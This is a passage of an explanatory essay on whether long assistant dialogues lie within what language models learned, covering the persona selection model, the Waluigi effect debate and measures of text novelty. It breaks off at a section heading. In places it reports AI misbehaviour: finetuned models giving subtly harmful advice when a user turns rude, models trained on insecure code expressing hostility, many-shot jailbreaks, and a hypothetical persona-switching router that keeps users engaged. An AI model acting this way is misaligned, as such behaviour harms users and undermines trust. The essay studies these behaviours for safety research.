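# Long assistant dialogues and pretrained language models: new combinations of familiar parts, or extrapolation?

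## The question and what depends on it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, and a conversation with one is a single growing document that the user and the model take turns adding to. Developers first train the model on a very large body of mostly human writing, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Hardly any of those documents look like an afternoon-long conversation in which one person and an AI assistant move from a software bug to a personal crisis. But the parts of such a conversation are ordinary, since people often write about software bugs and personal crises.

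A long assistant dialogue might be a new combination of familiar parts, which a well-trained model can continue about as competently as it continues a forum thread. Or it might lie beyond what the model learned in training, in which case the predictions are extrapolations and could go wrong in ways that short tests would miss. The difference matters for AI safety because some arguments for trusting assistants rest on the claim that a model settles into one consistent, well-behaved character as a conversation proceeds. Those arguments work only if the model still predicts well fifty turns in.

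### How a model writes a dialogue

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. A base model is a language model whose developers have trained it only to predict the next token of its training text, before any training as an assistant. The prefix is all the text so far, on which the model conditions its next prediction. To produce text, a program feeds the prefix to the model, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends that token to the prefix and starts again. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is therefore a product of single predictions:

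$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The procedure for predicting the next token treats all tokens in the prefix alike, whether the model produced them or a person typed them.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's turn, and let the model complete the Assistant's turn. One early prompt it cites opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. After these, a helpful reply is the most likely continuation. If the program does not stop the model at the end of the reply, the model goes on to write the user's next message, since that is what comes next in such a document. The result is a self-generated dialogue, a conversation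 in which the model wrote the earlier assistant turns and sometimes the user turns too.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues, adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more probable and poor ones less so. The model still predicts text token by token. Standard post-training scores only the assistant's tokens, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out, and uses the user's words only as context. One might therefore expect post-training to leave the model's predictions about users roughly unchanged.

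Post-training also changes how a model predicts user messages. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that used a coin flip to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50% across fifty variants of the test. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* replicates the effect on open-weight models, so it is probably not specific to one company's models. When a post-trained model writes both sides of a dialogue, the simulated user therefore already differs somewhat from the users in the human corpus.

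### What it means to predict a persona

Predicting text well requires predicting the people who write it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model cannot continue that story sensibly without some representation of what each character wants and knows. In this usage, a persona is a character or kind of speaker whose behaviour the model predicts.

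*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly, as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same persona can behave differently in different situations. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, so predicting their behaviour requires knowing both the persona and the situation. This is the main reason to hope that long dialogues are manageable. If a model has learned how a patient, honest person handles a broken program and how they handle a friend in tears, it may not need a document in which one follows the other.

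The cleanest way to state the hope uses an idealisation. The exact Bayesian predictor is an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis about the speaker by its prior probability and its fit to the prefix. Write $z$ for a persona. The predictor first computes how probable each persona is, given the prefix:

$$P(z\mid \text{prefix})=\frac{P(z)\,P(\text{prefix}\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}P(z')\,P(\text{prefix}\mid z')}$$

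and then averages the personas' predictions with those weights:

$$P(\text{next}\mid \text{prefix})=\sum_{z}P(z\mid \text{prefix})\,P(\text{next}\mid z,\text{prefix})$$

The text so far shifts weight toward personas that were more likely to produce it. *R$^2$A* (2026) writes a language model's output in the same form, where one factor represents which persona state applies in the context and another represents how that persona acts. It adds that the formula describes what the model computes overall and does not require two separate mechanisms inside the network.

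Real networks are amortized predictors. They have learned a fast map from prefix to prediction, which they use instead of working out the Bayesian answer from these sums each time. The error this introduces is the amortization gap.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in February 2026, applies this picture to finished assistants. They credit it to a line of earlier writers. According to the formal statement in *The persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and with it various hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training works like an update on evidence. When developers train the model to give output $y$ to input $x$, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution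 rather than a single fixed character, and the text of each conversation narrows it further. One can forecast what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

Some of the better evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests. These models went on to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The persona selection model's explanation is that a person who secretly puts vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely than average to be malicious. A fairly strict test supports this explanation. The same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which changed only what the code implied about its writer.

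The model's updating during the conversation matters most for long dialogues. *The persona selection model* uses this updating to explain many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that contain a long run of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. On this account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything, and the model continues accordingly. Sixty turns of ordinary conversation are also evidence about the Assistant, and the model wrote half of them.

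Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe several rival views. The "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, is that the network has aims of its own and acts the Assistant for its own reasons. The opposite view is that the network resembles an operating system, with no aims at all, on which simulated characters run. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a "router", a light mechanism for choosing which persona to present. A router could, for example, keep users engaged by switching personas even if no single persona wanted that. Another possibility is more directly relevant to long dialogues. The model may be continuing a story and not just a character, and in some stories a helpful protagonist later goes bad, so fifty good turns would not rule this out.

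They also grant that the simulation is only as good as the network that runs it. In one case they cite, researchers asked an assistant to repeat a single word many times, and the output eventually degenerated into text resembling pretraining data. Marks and colleagues read this as the Assistant persona breaking down. The document had become so strange that what a helpful person would say next no longer determined the prediction, so the Assistant's values don't explain the failure. Their account of assistants therefore already depends on how well the network predicts text after unusual prefixes.

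Anthropic's plain-language summary of *The persona selection model* raises a further worry, that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. *The persona selection model* itself lists the effect of scaling up reinforcement learning among its open questions. It reports an intuition, not a measurement, that its account did not become a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

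A more recent experiment complicates the updating rule. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helper gives good advice until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The researchers tested the model in ordinary multi-turn chats, a format unlike the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model finetuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. *Story Imprinting* notes that an effect from stories with no AI characters may conflict with the persona selection model. The two do seem to be in tension, because a good assistant could write a story about a treacherous helper on request, so by the logic of the insecure-code test the stories should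 have revealed little about the Assistant.

However, the Assistant picked up traits more often from helpful characters, who resembled it, than from dismissive ones. This is hard to explain without something like a common space of personas, in which some characters are closer to the Assistant than others. The result looks more like a reason to correct the rule for what counts as evidence than a reason to reject the persona picture.

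### The dispute over the Waluigi effect

People already disagreed three years earlier about whether a conversation settles into a good character. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character that a developer wants and "waluigi", after a villain in Nintendo's games, for an opposite character who may be hiding behind the same behaviour. Nardo claims that training a model toward a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit, and also makes a conjecture about long conversations, which is the relevant part here.

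Nardo argued that the model's output starts as a weighted mixture of the two characters. Some behaviour, such as open rebellion, is likely for the waluigi and almost impossible for the luigi, so a single instance of it permanently removes the luigi from the mixture. No behaviour rules out the waluigi in the same way, because the waluigi is imitating the luigi and can do anything the luigi does. Every turn therefore carries some chance of a permanent switch to the waluigi, and Nardo concluded that, given enough turns, the conversation ends with the waluigi.

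The post calls this a tentative conjecture. Its observational evidence comes from conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not turn friendly again. That evidence is thin, because the transcripts people share are the alarming ones. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) later modelled the effect formally, with several component distributions that combine to produce a network's overall behaviour and shift when training constrains that behaviour.

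A commenter under the post objected that the conclusion does not follow, and another, agreeing, supplied a toy example that shows why. Suppose a well-behaved persona always says A. A deceptive persona says A or B with equal chance each turn. The prior is even. Each A is twice as probable under the well-behaved persona, so each A doubles the odds in its favour, and after $n$ A's in a row the deceptive persona has probability

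$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid A^n)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}=\frac{1}{2^n+1}$$

The chance that the next turn is a B is half of that. It starts at 1/4, then falls to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. The probability of never seeing a B is the product of the chances of escaping it at each turn:

$$\frac34\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac9{10}\cdot\frac{17}{18}\cdots=\frac12$$

There is a quicker way to get the same number. Drawing turns one at a time from an exact Bayesian predictor gives the same distribution over dialogues as choosing a persona by coin toss at the start and using it for every turn. The deceptive persona is chosen in half of the runs and eventually says B, which never appears in the other half. A switch can therefore be possible at every turn without being certain to happen eventually, provided that its probability shrinks fast enough.

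That result holds for a perfect predictor. Another commenter pointed out that a limited memory could make Nardo's conclusion correct. If the predictor starts from the even prior and updates on only the last ten turns, the probability of the deceptive persona never falls below $1/(2^{10}+1)=1/1025$, however long the good behaviour has lasted, and the chance of a B never falls below 1/2050.

| A's in a row so far | Probability of the deceptive persona, full memory | Chance that the next turn is B, full memory | Chance that the next turn is B, ten-turn memory |
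|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 1/66 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 1/2050 |
| 60 | about $9\times10^{-19}$ | about $4\times10^{-19}$ | 1/2050 |

If each turn has a constant 1/2050 chance of producing a B, one is certain to appear eventually, after about 2,050 more turns on average. If the deceptive persona then says only B, as the commenter proposed, the ten-turn memory soon contains only B's and the well-behaved persona never returns.

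Suppose the first ten turns in a dialogue of realistic length have all been A's. The forgetful predictor has a 2.4% chance of producing a B over the next fifty turns, compared with 0.1% for the exact predictor. An error too small to notice at any single turn therefore makes a B about 25 times as likely over those fifty turns.

A dialogue of sixty turns fits whole into what current models can read at once, so the literal memory limit is not the main worry there. But a predictor's error can have a floor for other reasons. The commenter who raised the memory limit suspected that most imperfections would have a similar effect, because many small pieces of evidence for good behaviour are harder to keep track of than one large piece against it. Convergence to the good character depends on small errors staying small over many turns. If a network's per-turn chance of a slip levels off at some value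 $\varepsilon$ above zero, the probability of getting through $T$ turns without one is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. An unfamiliar prefix is an obvious place for such a floor to appear.

Nardo conceded that the commenters were probably right about the arithmetic and that the switch is not inevitable. He added that a conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly. Two difficulties remain, and both affect even the exact predictor.

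The toy deceiver says B half the time, so ten A's in a row all but rule it out. If it said B on only 1% of turns, its probability would still be about 35% after sixty A's in a row. Nardo argued that training has already removed the deceivers that give themselves away often, and that the remaining ones wait for a particular trigger. Good behaviour before the trigger is no evidence against such a persona, because both characters say A every time and the odds don't change. The finetuned model in *Story Imprinting*, which would have looked fine over any number of polite turns, shows that a network can acquire this kind of behaviour.

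The toy example also assumes that "behaves well for ever" is one of the hypotheses. One commenter questioned why a model's distribution should contain that hypothesis. A network may have learned something closer to tendencies for the next step, given the history, and if every persona has some chance of turning bad, there is no permanently good one to converge on. Nardo noted a related weakness in talking about personas at all, which is that the same predictive distribution can be split into personas in many ways, with no mathematical basis for choosing the right one. The mixture formula is useful for working out what follows if a model handles evidence about its speaker correctly, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does so.

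### A running example

An invented dialogue makes these questions concrete. It has 60 turns, each a user message and the assistant's reply, and a single post-trained model writes both sides.

For the first 29 turns, the user and the assistant debug a program. The user pastes error messages, the assistant proposes fixes, some fail, and they narrow the fault down to a function that mishandles dates. At turn 30 the user writes that the program was due last week, that they have not slept properly since, and that they expect to lose their job. The conversation stays on the user's distress until turn 50, when the user asks what it is like for the assistant to sit through all this, and whether any of it will stay with the assistant afterwards. The last eleven turns are about the assistant's nature. At about 400 tokens a turn, the conversation takes about 24,000 successive predictions.

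Each stretch resembles plenty of training text, such as programming forums, letters to a worried friend, interviews with real chatbots and scenes with fictional ones. A document that contains all three stretches in this order, with one speaker answering throughout, is probably very rare. By turn 50, the prefix contains a lot of evidence about how the assistant treats a bug, a fair amount about how it treats a person in trouble, and almost none about how it describes itself. How much the earlier turns determine the later ones depends on how strongly those traits are correlated among the speakers the model learned from. A patient forum regular, a well-made AI product and a fictional machine with a secret could all have produced the same first 49 turns, but they would answer the fiftieth quite differently.

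## Deciding what is familiar and what is new in a dialogue

No training corpus is likely to contain the 60-turn dialogue, or anything close to it from beginning to end. The same is true of almost every long text, including those that models continue well, so the dialogue's absence from the corpus doesn't show that a model continuing it must be extrapolating. That judgement has to rest on something smaller than the whole document.

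### Why the rarity of the whole proves nothing

Information theory measures improbability in bits. A token to which a predictor gave probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, a token with probability 1/4 carries two, and the bits of successive tokens add up. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, work with 1.8 bits per token, a figure they base on the best published results for predicting the Pile. The Pile is a corpus of 334 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and email. At that rate, the running example with its 24,000 tokens has probability

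$$2^{-1.8\times 24{,}000}=2^{-43{,}200}\approx 10^{-13{,}000}$$

An equally long forum thread about motorcycle repair has about the same probability as the dialogue. Even a 500-token news item has a probability of only about $10^{-271}$. The exact number of bits per token hardly matters, since at one bit per token the dialogue's probability would still be only about $10^{-7{,}200}$.

The same arithmetic shows how short a span has to be before one can expect to find it in a corpus. If every token carries at least 1.8 bits, the chance that a new span of $n$ tokens appears somewhere in a corpus of $|C|$ tokens is at most

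$$|C|\cdot 2^{-1.8n}$$

For the Pile, $|C|$ is about $2^{38}$, so the limit drops below 1 at around 22 tokens and then shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 with each further token. Merrill and colleagues assume that one token in ten can be fully predictable, and conclude that nearly all spans of 23 tokens or more should be new. They say this assumption may be too strong. With a corpus a hundred times larger, the limit would drop below 1 only about four tokens later. By this measure, almost any new text stops having an exact match in the corpus after a sentence or two.

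Human writing matches the calculation. In text that people wrote after the Pile's collection date, Merrill and colleagues found that 98% of ten-token spans and practically all hundred-token spans did not appear in the Pile. But a quarter of the Pile's own held-out documents shared a fifty-token span with the training portion, which they attribute to duplicated documents.

A more probable text is not necessarily more normal. When Merrill and colleagues had a model search for a highly probable document instead of drawing tokens at random, it produced a text with 408 consecutive tokens copied from its training data. Ordinary text has a tiny total probability because it is a series of mildly surprising choices.

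Surprise per token is more informative than total surprise. If a predictor's expected surprise is about 1.8 bits per token and its actual surprise on a passage averages six, the passage is unusual for that predictor, whatever its length. In the running example, a short burst of surprise at turn 30 would only reflect the change of subject, but a rate that stayed high for the next twenty turns would be a reason for concern. However, this check can miss unfamiliar dialogue that the model generated itself. When a model samples its own tokens, the surprise rate is usually close to the expected rate, so a low rate doesn't show that the training data contained anything similar.

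The *kind* of document is rare too, not just this particular string of tokens, but how rare it is depends on how finely one describes it. Documents in which somebody gets help from a patient expert are common, while documents that move from a bug to a crisis to questions about the expert's nature in sixty turns are very rare. With enough detail, any document is the only one of its kind. The argument therefore needs a reason to prefer one level of description over another.

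### Three tests of interpolation

People in machine learning usually ask whether a new case requires interpolation or extrapolation, meaning whether it lies within or beyond what the training data cover. Three tests for this are in use, and they give very different results for dialogues.

The convex hull test is geometrical. It represents each training example as a point in a space with many dimensions. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new example inside the hull is interpolation, and anything outside is extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition modern networks are practically always extrapolating. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions.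 As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

Text-processing systems often represent a passage as a vector of 768 numbers. For $d=768$, the threshold is about $5\times10^{112}$ examples, far more than anyone could collect.

Real data are not spread uniformly in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested photographs. They used a vision network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The network represents each image as 512 numbers, and they examined small random selections of these. With 10 numbers, 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Since networks do very well on such images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure.

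*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometrical reason, which is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its surface. In a 768-dimensional ball, 99.96% of the volume is within the outermost 1% of the radius. A new point therefore tends to fall outside the hull of the earlier ones, even if it comes from the same distribution. The running example is new by the hull test, but so is a routine question about a date format. The test also fails to identify some unfamiliar texts as new. The point halfway between a sonnet and an error log is inside the hull, but a text corresponding to it would be unfamiliar to any reader.

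A text passes the support test if it has non-zero probability under the training distribution. Only copies pass if "training distribution" means the documents that the developers collected, but almost any text passes if it means the process by which people produce documents, because somebody could have typed practically anything. A standard language model also assigns non-zero probability to every possible string of tokens, including 24,000 tokens picked at random.

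The support test makes sense in theory because an exact Bayesian predictor has a well-defined prediction for any prefix of non-zero probability, however small. But developers train a real network on its average loss, and prefixes that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to that average. Suppose a network's average loss over the training distribution is 0.01 bits per token above the best possible. For a type of prefix that makes up a fraction $p$ of that distribution, the average excess can be as high as $0.01/p$. If $p$ is one in a million, this allows an excess of 10,000 bits per token, while blind guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of only about 17 bits. So even an excellent average does not guarantee that the network does better than blind guessing on such a rare type of prefix. For example, the assistant that broke down after repeating one word many times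 did so on a prefix of non-zero probability.

The parts test checks whether training contained all the parts of a text, including the ways they join. Unlike the other two tests, it gives different results for different dialogues, and it shows where in a dialogue to look for problems.

| Text | Convex hull test | Support test | Parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new forum thread about a common bug | New | Familiar | Familiar |
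| The running example | New | Familiar | Familiar at small scale, doubtful at large scale |
| 24,000 tokens picked at random | Almost certainly new | Familiar | New, because the tokens do not join in any known way |

The parts test also depends on the level of description. Every text passes if the parts are single tokens, and no new text passes if they are whole documents. One sensible approach is to count something as a part if the next token depends on it. In a dialogue, the next token depends on the sentence so far, the purpose of the current message, the register, who is speaking, the previous message, and sometimes something much earlier. These are the levels at which a gap in the training data could make predictions worse.

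Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A model may have seen every part in training and still combine them wrongly. Whether it does depends on the coverage of its training data, meaning which swaps between parts the data show to be safe.

### The parts of a dialogue

The smallest parts are phrases, from a couple of words up to a sentence. Turns are the next level up, and each is a single message with a recognisable purpose, such as reporting an error, asking for the exact version number or saying thank you. A style is a way of writing that runs through many turns, such as terse and technical, or warm and slightly formal. A speaker is a persona, which can have more than one style.

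Joining these parts takes two more kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of transitions, or which turns tend to follow which. For example, a suggested fix usually follows an error message, and technical details rarely follow a confession of despair. The second is knowledge of relations between distant turns. For example, the assistant may ask at turn 41 about a sister the user mentioned at turn 4, or somebody who was blunt about bad code may later be blunt about grief.

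Relations between distant turns are the least likely of these parts to be familiar. If a rough classification has 100 kinds of turn, there are 10,000 possible transitions and a trillion possible sequences of six turns, so examples of any one pattern quickly become rarer as patterns get longer. Distance makes them rarer still, because only long documents contain examples of how turns that are far apart relate to each other.

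In the running example, 59 of the 1,770 pairs of turns are neighbours, and 1,275 pairs are ten or more turns apart. Most of these distant pairs pose no difficulty because the two turns have no bearing on each other. Many of the relations that do matter follow general rules. For example, a model can learn from novels, court transcripts and long forum threads that people remember what they have been told about someone's sister, and this rule holds at a distance of forty turns as well as four. The vulnerable relations are the ones without such a rule, such as how a speaker's patience with a bug bears on what it says about its own nature.

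Some evidence on transitions comes from *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation on using language models to imitate human users. In one experiment, models wrote the next user turn in real dialogues between two people working through a practical task. A classifier labelled each generated turn by its function, such as giving information or making a request. Kang measured the mismatch between the distributions of these labels and those of the human turns, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the base model of Mistral Small 24B, the mismatch was 0.18 for single turns, 0.28 for sequences of two and 0.33 for sequences of three. Other base models gave similar figures.

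This is weak support for the idea that joining turns is harder than writing them. Sequences of three contain the sequences of two, so the measure could hardly have fallen as the sequences got longer, and rare sequences add noise. Comparing two samples of human dialogue would have shown how much of the rise to expect by default.

### How familiar generated text is

The most direct measurements of novelty concern phrases. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not appear in the training data. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) measured it for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and for three smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles. In the smaller models' output, 2% to 3% of two-word runs and 17% to 22% of three-word runs were new, compared with 6% and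 31% in human-written articles. Most runs of five or more words were new, as were almost all runs longer than six.

McCoy and colleagues also parsed the sentences. Transformer-XL, one of the smaller models, gave 74% of its sentences an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness" from familiar pieces. These models were combining known words and grammar in new ways. GPT-2's new text was usually well formed, but fairly often it had problems of meaning, such as contradicting itself. A contradiction is a failure in how two statements relate, so GPT-2 was combining small parts well but sometimes failing with larger ones. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and current models contradict themselves far less, so the result is now useful only for showing which kind of combination fails first.

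Merrill and colleagues repeated the measurement with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. In text from the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, 93% of ten-token runs were new, compared with 98% in human text. This reverses the earlier finding for longer runs, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and corpora may explain the difference. Much of the long copied text was software licences and standard blocks of code. Novelty stayed roughly constant throughout 1,000-token texts, both human and generated.

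Merrill and colleagues also found that Pythia predicts familiar phrases better. For runs longer than ten tokens, its loss on the final token was about half as large when the training data contained the whole run. They acknowledge that some of those runs may be easier to complete for other reasons.

Assistant dialogues come from post-trained models, and post-training can make a model's writing overlap less with existing text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news articles, college essays, fiction and two other genres. For each word in a continuation, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human continuations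 had the longest matches, followed by those of the base models and then the post-trained models.

The gap between human and base-model text is hard to interpret because the collection may contain some of the articles and essays that the human continuations came from. The comparison between base and post-trained models doesn't have that problem. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base models' as AI-written. Assistant style therefore seems less familiar, relative to older human writing, than a base model's default style.

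Two passages can say the same thing in different words, so *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty by meaning. The method converts passages into vectors, searches a model's entire pretraining corpus for the closest match, and divides the similarity score by the score that new human text typically gets. A result of 1 means that the passage is about as close to the corpus as new human writing typically is. The paper applied this method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, and found that they stayed close to their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram matching indicates. When continuing human documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher.

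Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made both the content and the wording more novel. Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers here, to avoid treating nonsense as novel, but their filter looks rather loose in one example. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the tuned model replied that gum can cause a blockage and is best avoided. They counted this as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. At least some of the added novelty may therefore be error. The largest model in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in much larger ones.

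Davydov and colleagues compared passages of up to 500 tokens, a little more than one turn of the running example. Their method and the n-gram counts measure familiarity at the scale of phrases and turns. They don't measure whether the relation between turn 5 and turn 50 is familiar from training.

### Assistant dialogues in the training data

The most relevant training documents would be real conversations between people and AI assistants. Most conversations in the public collections are short. *WildChat* (2024) describes 1,009,245 conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They average 2.52 turns, where a turn is one exchange. About 59% have a single turn and so contain no transition between exchanges. Only 3.7%, or about 37,000, have more than ten turns and so can contain two turns that are ten or more apart. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar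 size, averages 2 turns according to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024).

Conversations that people chose to publish run longer. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analyses 87,957 transcripts from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their ChatGPT conversations. About two thirds ended within ten messages, but a few had more than 700. The paper attributes these very long transcripts to some users not opening a new chat when they had finished with a topic. If so, they are the closest known match to the running example, since one assistant answers throughout while the subject changes.

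More recent collections are larger, but a smaller share of their data is conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) works with an expanded WildChat of 4.8 million conversations and reports huge, irregular spikes in the later data. It uses only the conversations from before September 2024 to avoid what it describes as non-conversational activity.

Little is known about how many such transcripts reach pretraining, because the developers of leading models publish little about their data. The Pythia models can have seen hardly any, since they were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Later web text does contain assistant transcripts, in blog posts, news stories, shared logs and datasets such as WildChat. At 400 tokens per turn, all of WildChat comes to roughly a billion tokens. The training corpora of OLMo and OLMo 2, two generations of fully open models, hold 2.6 and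 4.2 trillion tokens, according to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), so WildChat would make up about 0.02% of the larger one. That could well be enough to teach a model the style of an assistant, since every reply shows that style. It is much less clear that it could teach a model how an assistant behaves at turn 50, after twenty turns of a user's distress.

In the 2023 dispute about the Waluigi effect, one commenter on Nardo's post expected the collapse into a bad character to mostly go away once models had trained on more conversations with helpful AI assistants. There were few such conversations at the time, so a model had to extrapolate from fiction, where helpers often turn out to be traitors. The commenter proposed training data in which the assistant never really turns bad and returns to its usual behaviour after small lapses. A model could then learn that helpful assistants are a separate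 kind of speaker, to which the conventions of human stories do not apply.

The proposal is to add two missing parts, a speaker and a distant relation in which a lapse is followed later by recovery. Adding the speaker seems plausible, and the growth of transcripts on the web has probably done some of this already. Adding the relation depends on which transcripts a model is trained on, because a single exchange can show an assistant being helpful but not slipping and later recovering. The commenter also foresaw side effects, including that models might become more self-aware, and regretted that the available data already included Bing's hostile conversations.

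### How well base models predict human turns

Half of every assistant dialogue consists of user messages, so whether those are familiar matters too. Kang argues that base models predict them well because they learned from text by very many people, and that post-training makes models worse at this. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report figures in *Flipping the Dialogue* that suggest the opposite. The table converts both sets of results to bits of surprise per token of real human turns, where lower is better. The last two rows come from Naous and colleagues, and PRISM is another collection of conversations with assistants.

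| Source of the human turns | Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Mistral Small 24B | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mistral Small 24B | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Qwen3 14B | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| WildChat | Llama 3 8B | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| PRISM | Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The models divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons down a column are only approximate, but the reversal between base and post-trained versions is real. Naous and colleagues' figures are probably higher partly because they scored all user messages, including opening ones, which could be about anything. On the chat collections, Kang scored the last user message of a conversation already under way. This difference doesn't obviously explain the reversal.

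How the dialogue was presented to the base model may also matter. In tests by Naous and colleagues, a base model with 1 billion parameters predicted WildChat users' messages better than the one with 8 billion, at 5.2 bits against 6.6. Larger models normally predict text better, so the 8-billion model's result looks more like a problem with the format than a poor fit to how people write.

Naous and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's turns. Its surprise fell to 2.5 bits on new WildChat users and to 3.9 on PRISM, which it had not trained on. Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from a post-trained one. A moderate amount of data therefore fixed most of the problem, which suggests that the base model had already learned the patterns needed to imitate a chatbot user, but mainly combined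 them in the wrong proportions.

Kang also compared large sets of generated and real turns, using a score that equals 1 when the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit, LMSYS and WildChat, and the post-trained models scored lower. Single human turns seem to be familiar to a base model that receives the real preceding conversation in a natural format.

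When post-trained models played someone planning a trip, they stated three to seven times as many of that person's preferences per message as real people or base models did. The version of Qwen3 14B trained with reinforcement learning predicted its own imitations of Reddit users well, at 1.7 bits per token, but predicted real Reddit users poorly, at 6.4. So when such a model writes both sides of a dialogue, it can assign the text high probability even though the user has become less like the people in the training data.

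### The parts of the running example

The phrases in the 60-turn dialogue should cause no difficulty. Any stretch longer than about 23 tokens is probably new, but the same is true of a newspaper. The individual turns are also familiar, since there are many precedents for pasted error messages, sleepless nights and questions about what it is like to be a chatbot. The styles of both speakers are a little further from older human writing, because a post-trained model writes the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The simulated user is likely to explain the bug more completely and describe the distress more neatly than a person would.

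Nearly all the transitions are ordinary. Of the 59 steps from one turn to the next, 57 stay within a subject. The step to turn 30 has precedents in chats between colleagues where someone admits that a deadline is making them miserable. The step to turn 50, where a person in distress asks how the helper is coping, happens between friends and in fiction. People ask this of software less often, but a model could still treat it as an instance of a familiar pattern.

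The user's persistence to turn 40 is more unusual than either step. Most WildChat conversations end after a single exchange, and Naous and colleagues note that assistant models playing users rarely end a conversation. A conversation this long may shift the model's predictions toward those for another sort of document, perhaps fiction or a test.

It is doubtful whether the assistant, as a speaker, is familiar from the training data. The data contains patient programmers, kind listeners and chatbots that talk about themselves, and many people who are both patient programmers and kind listeners. But a speaker who is all three appears mainly in recent assistant transcripts, few of which are long enough to show all three traits.

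At turn 50, the user also asks whether the assistant will remember any of the conversation afterwards. Some parts of a good answer, such as recalling the lost sleep and the function that mishandled dates, follow general rules. The rest depends on how an entity that behaved like this for 49 turns would describe its own memory and inner life. The corpus contains many such descriptions, in product documentation, interviews and novels, but hardly any of them come after a conversation like this one.

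## What experiments say about new combinations of known parts

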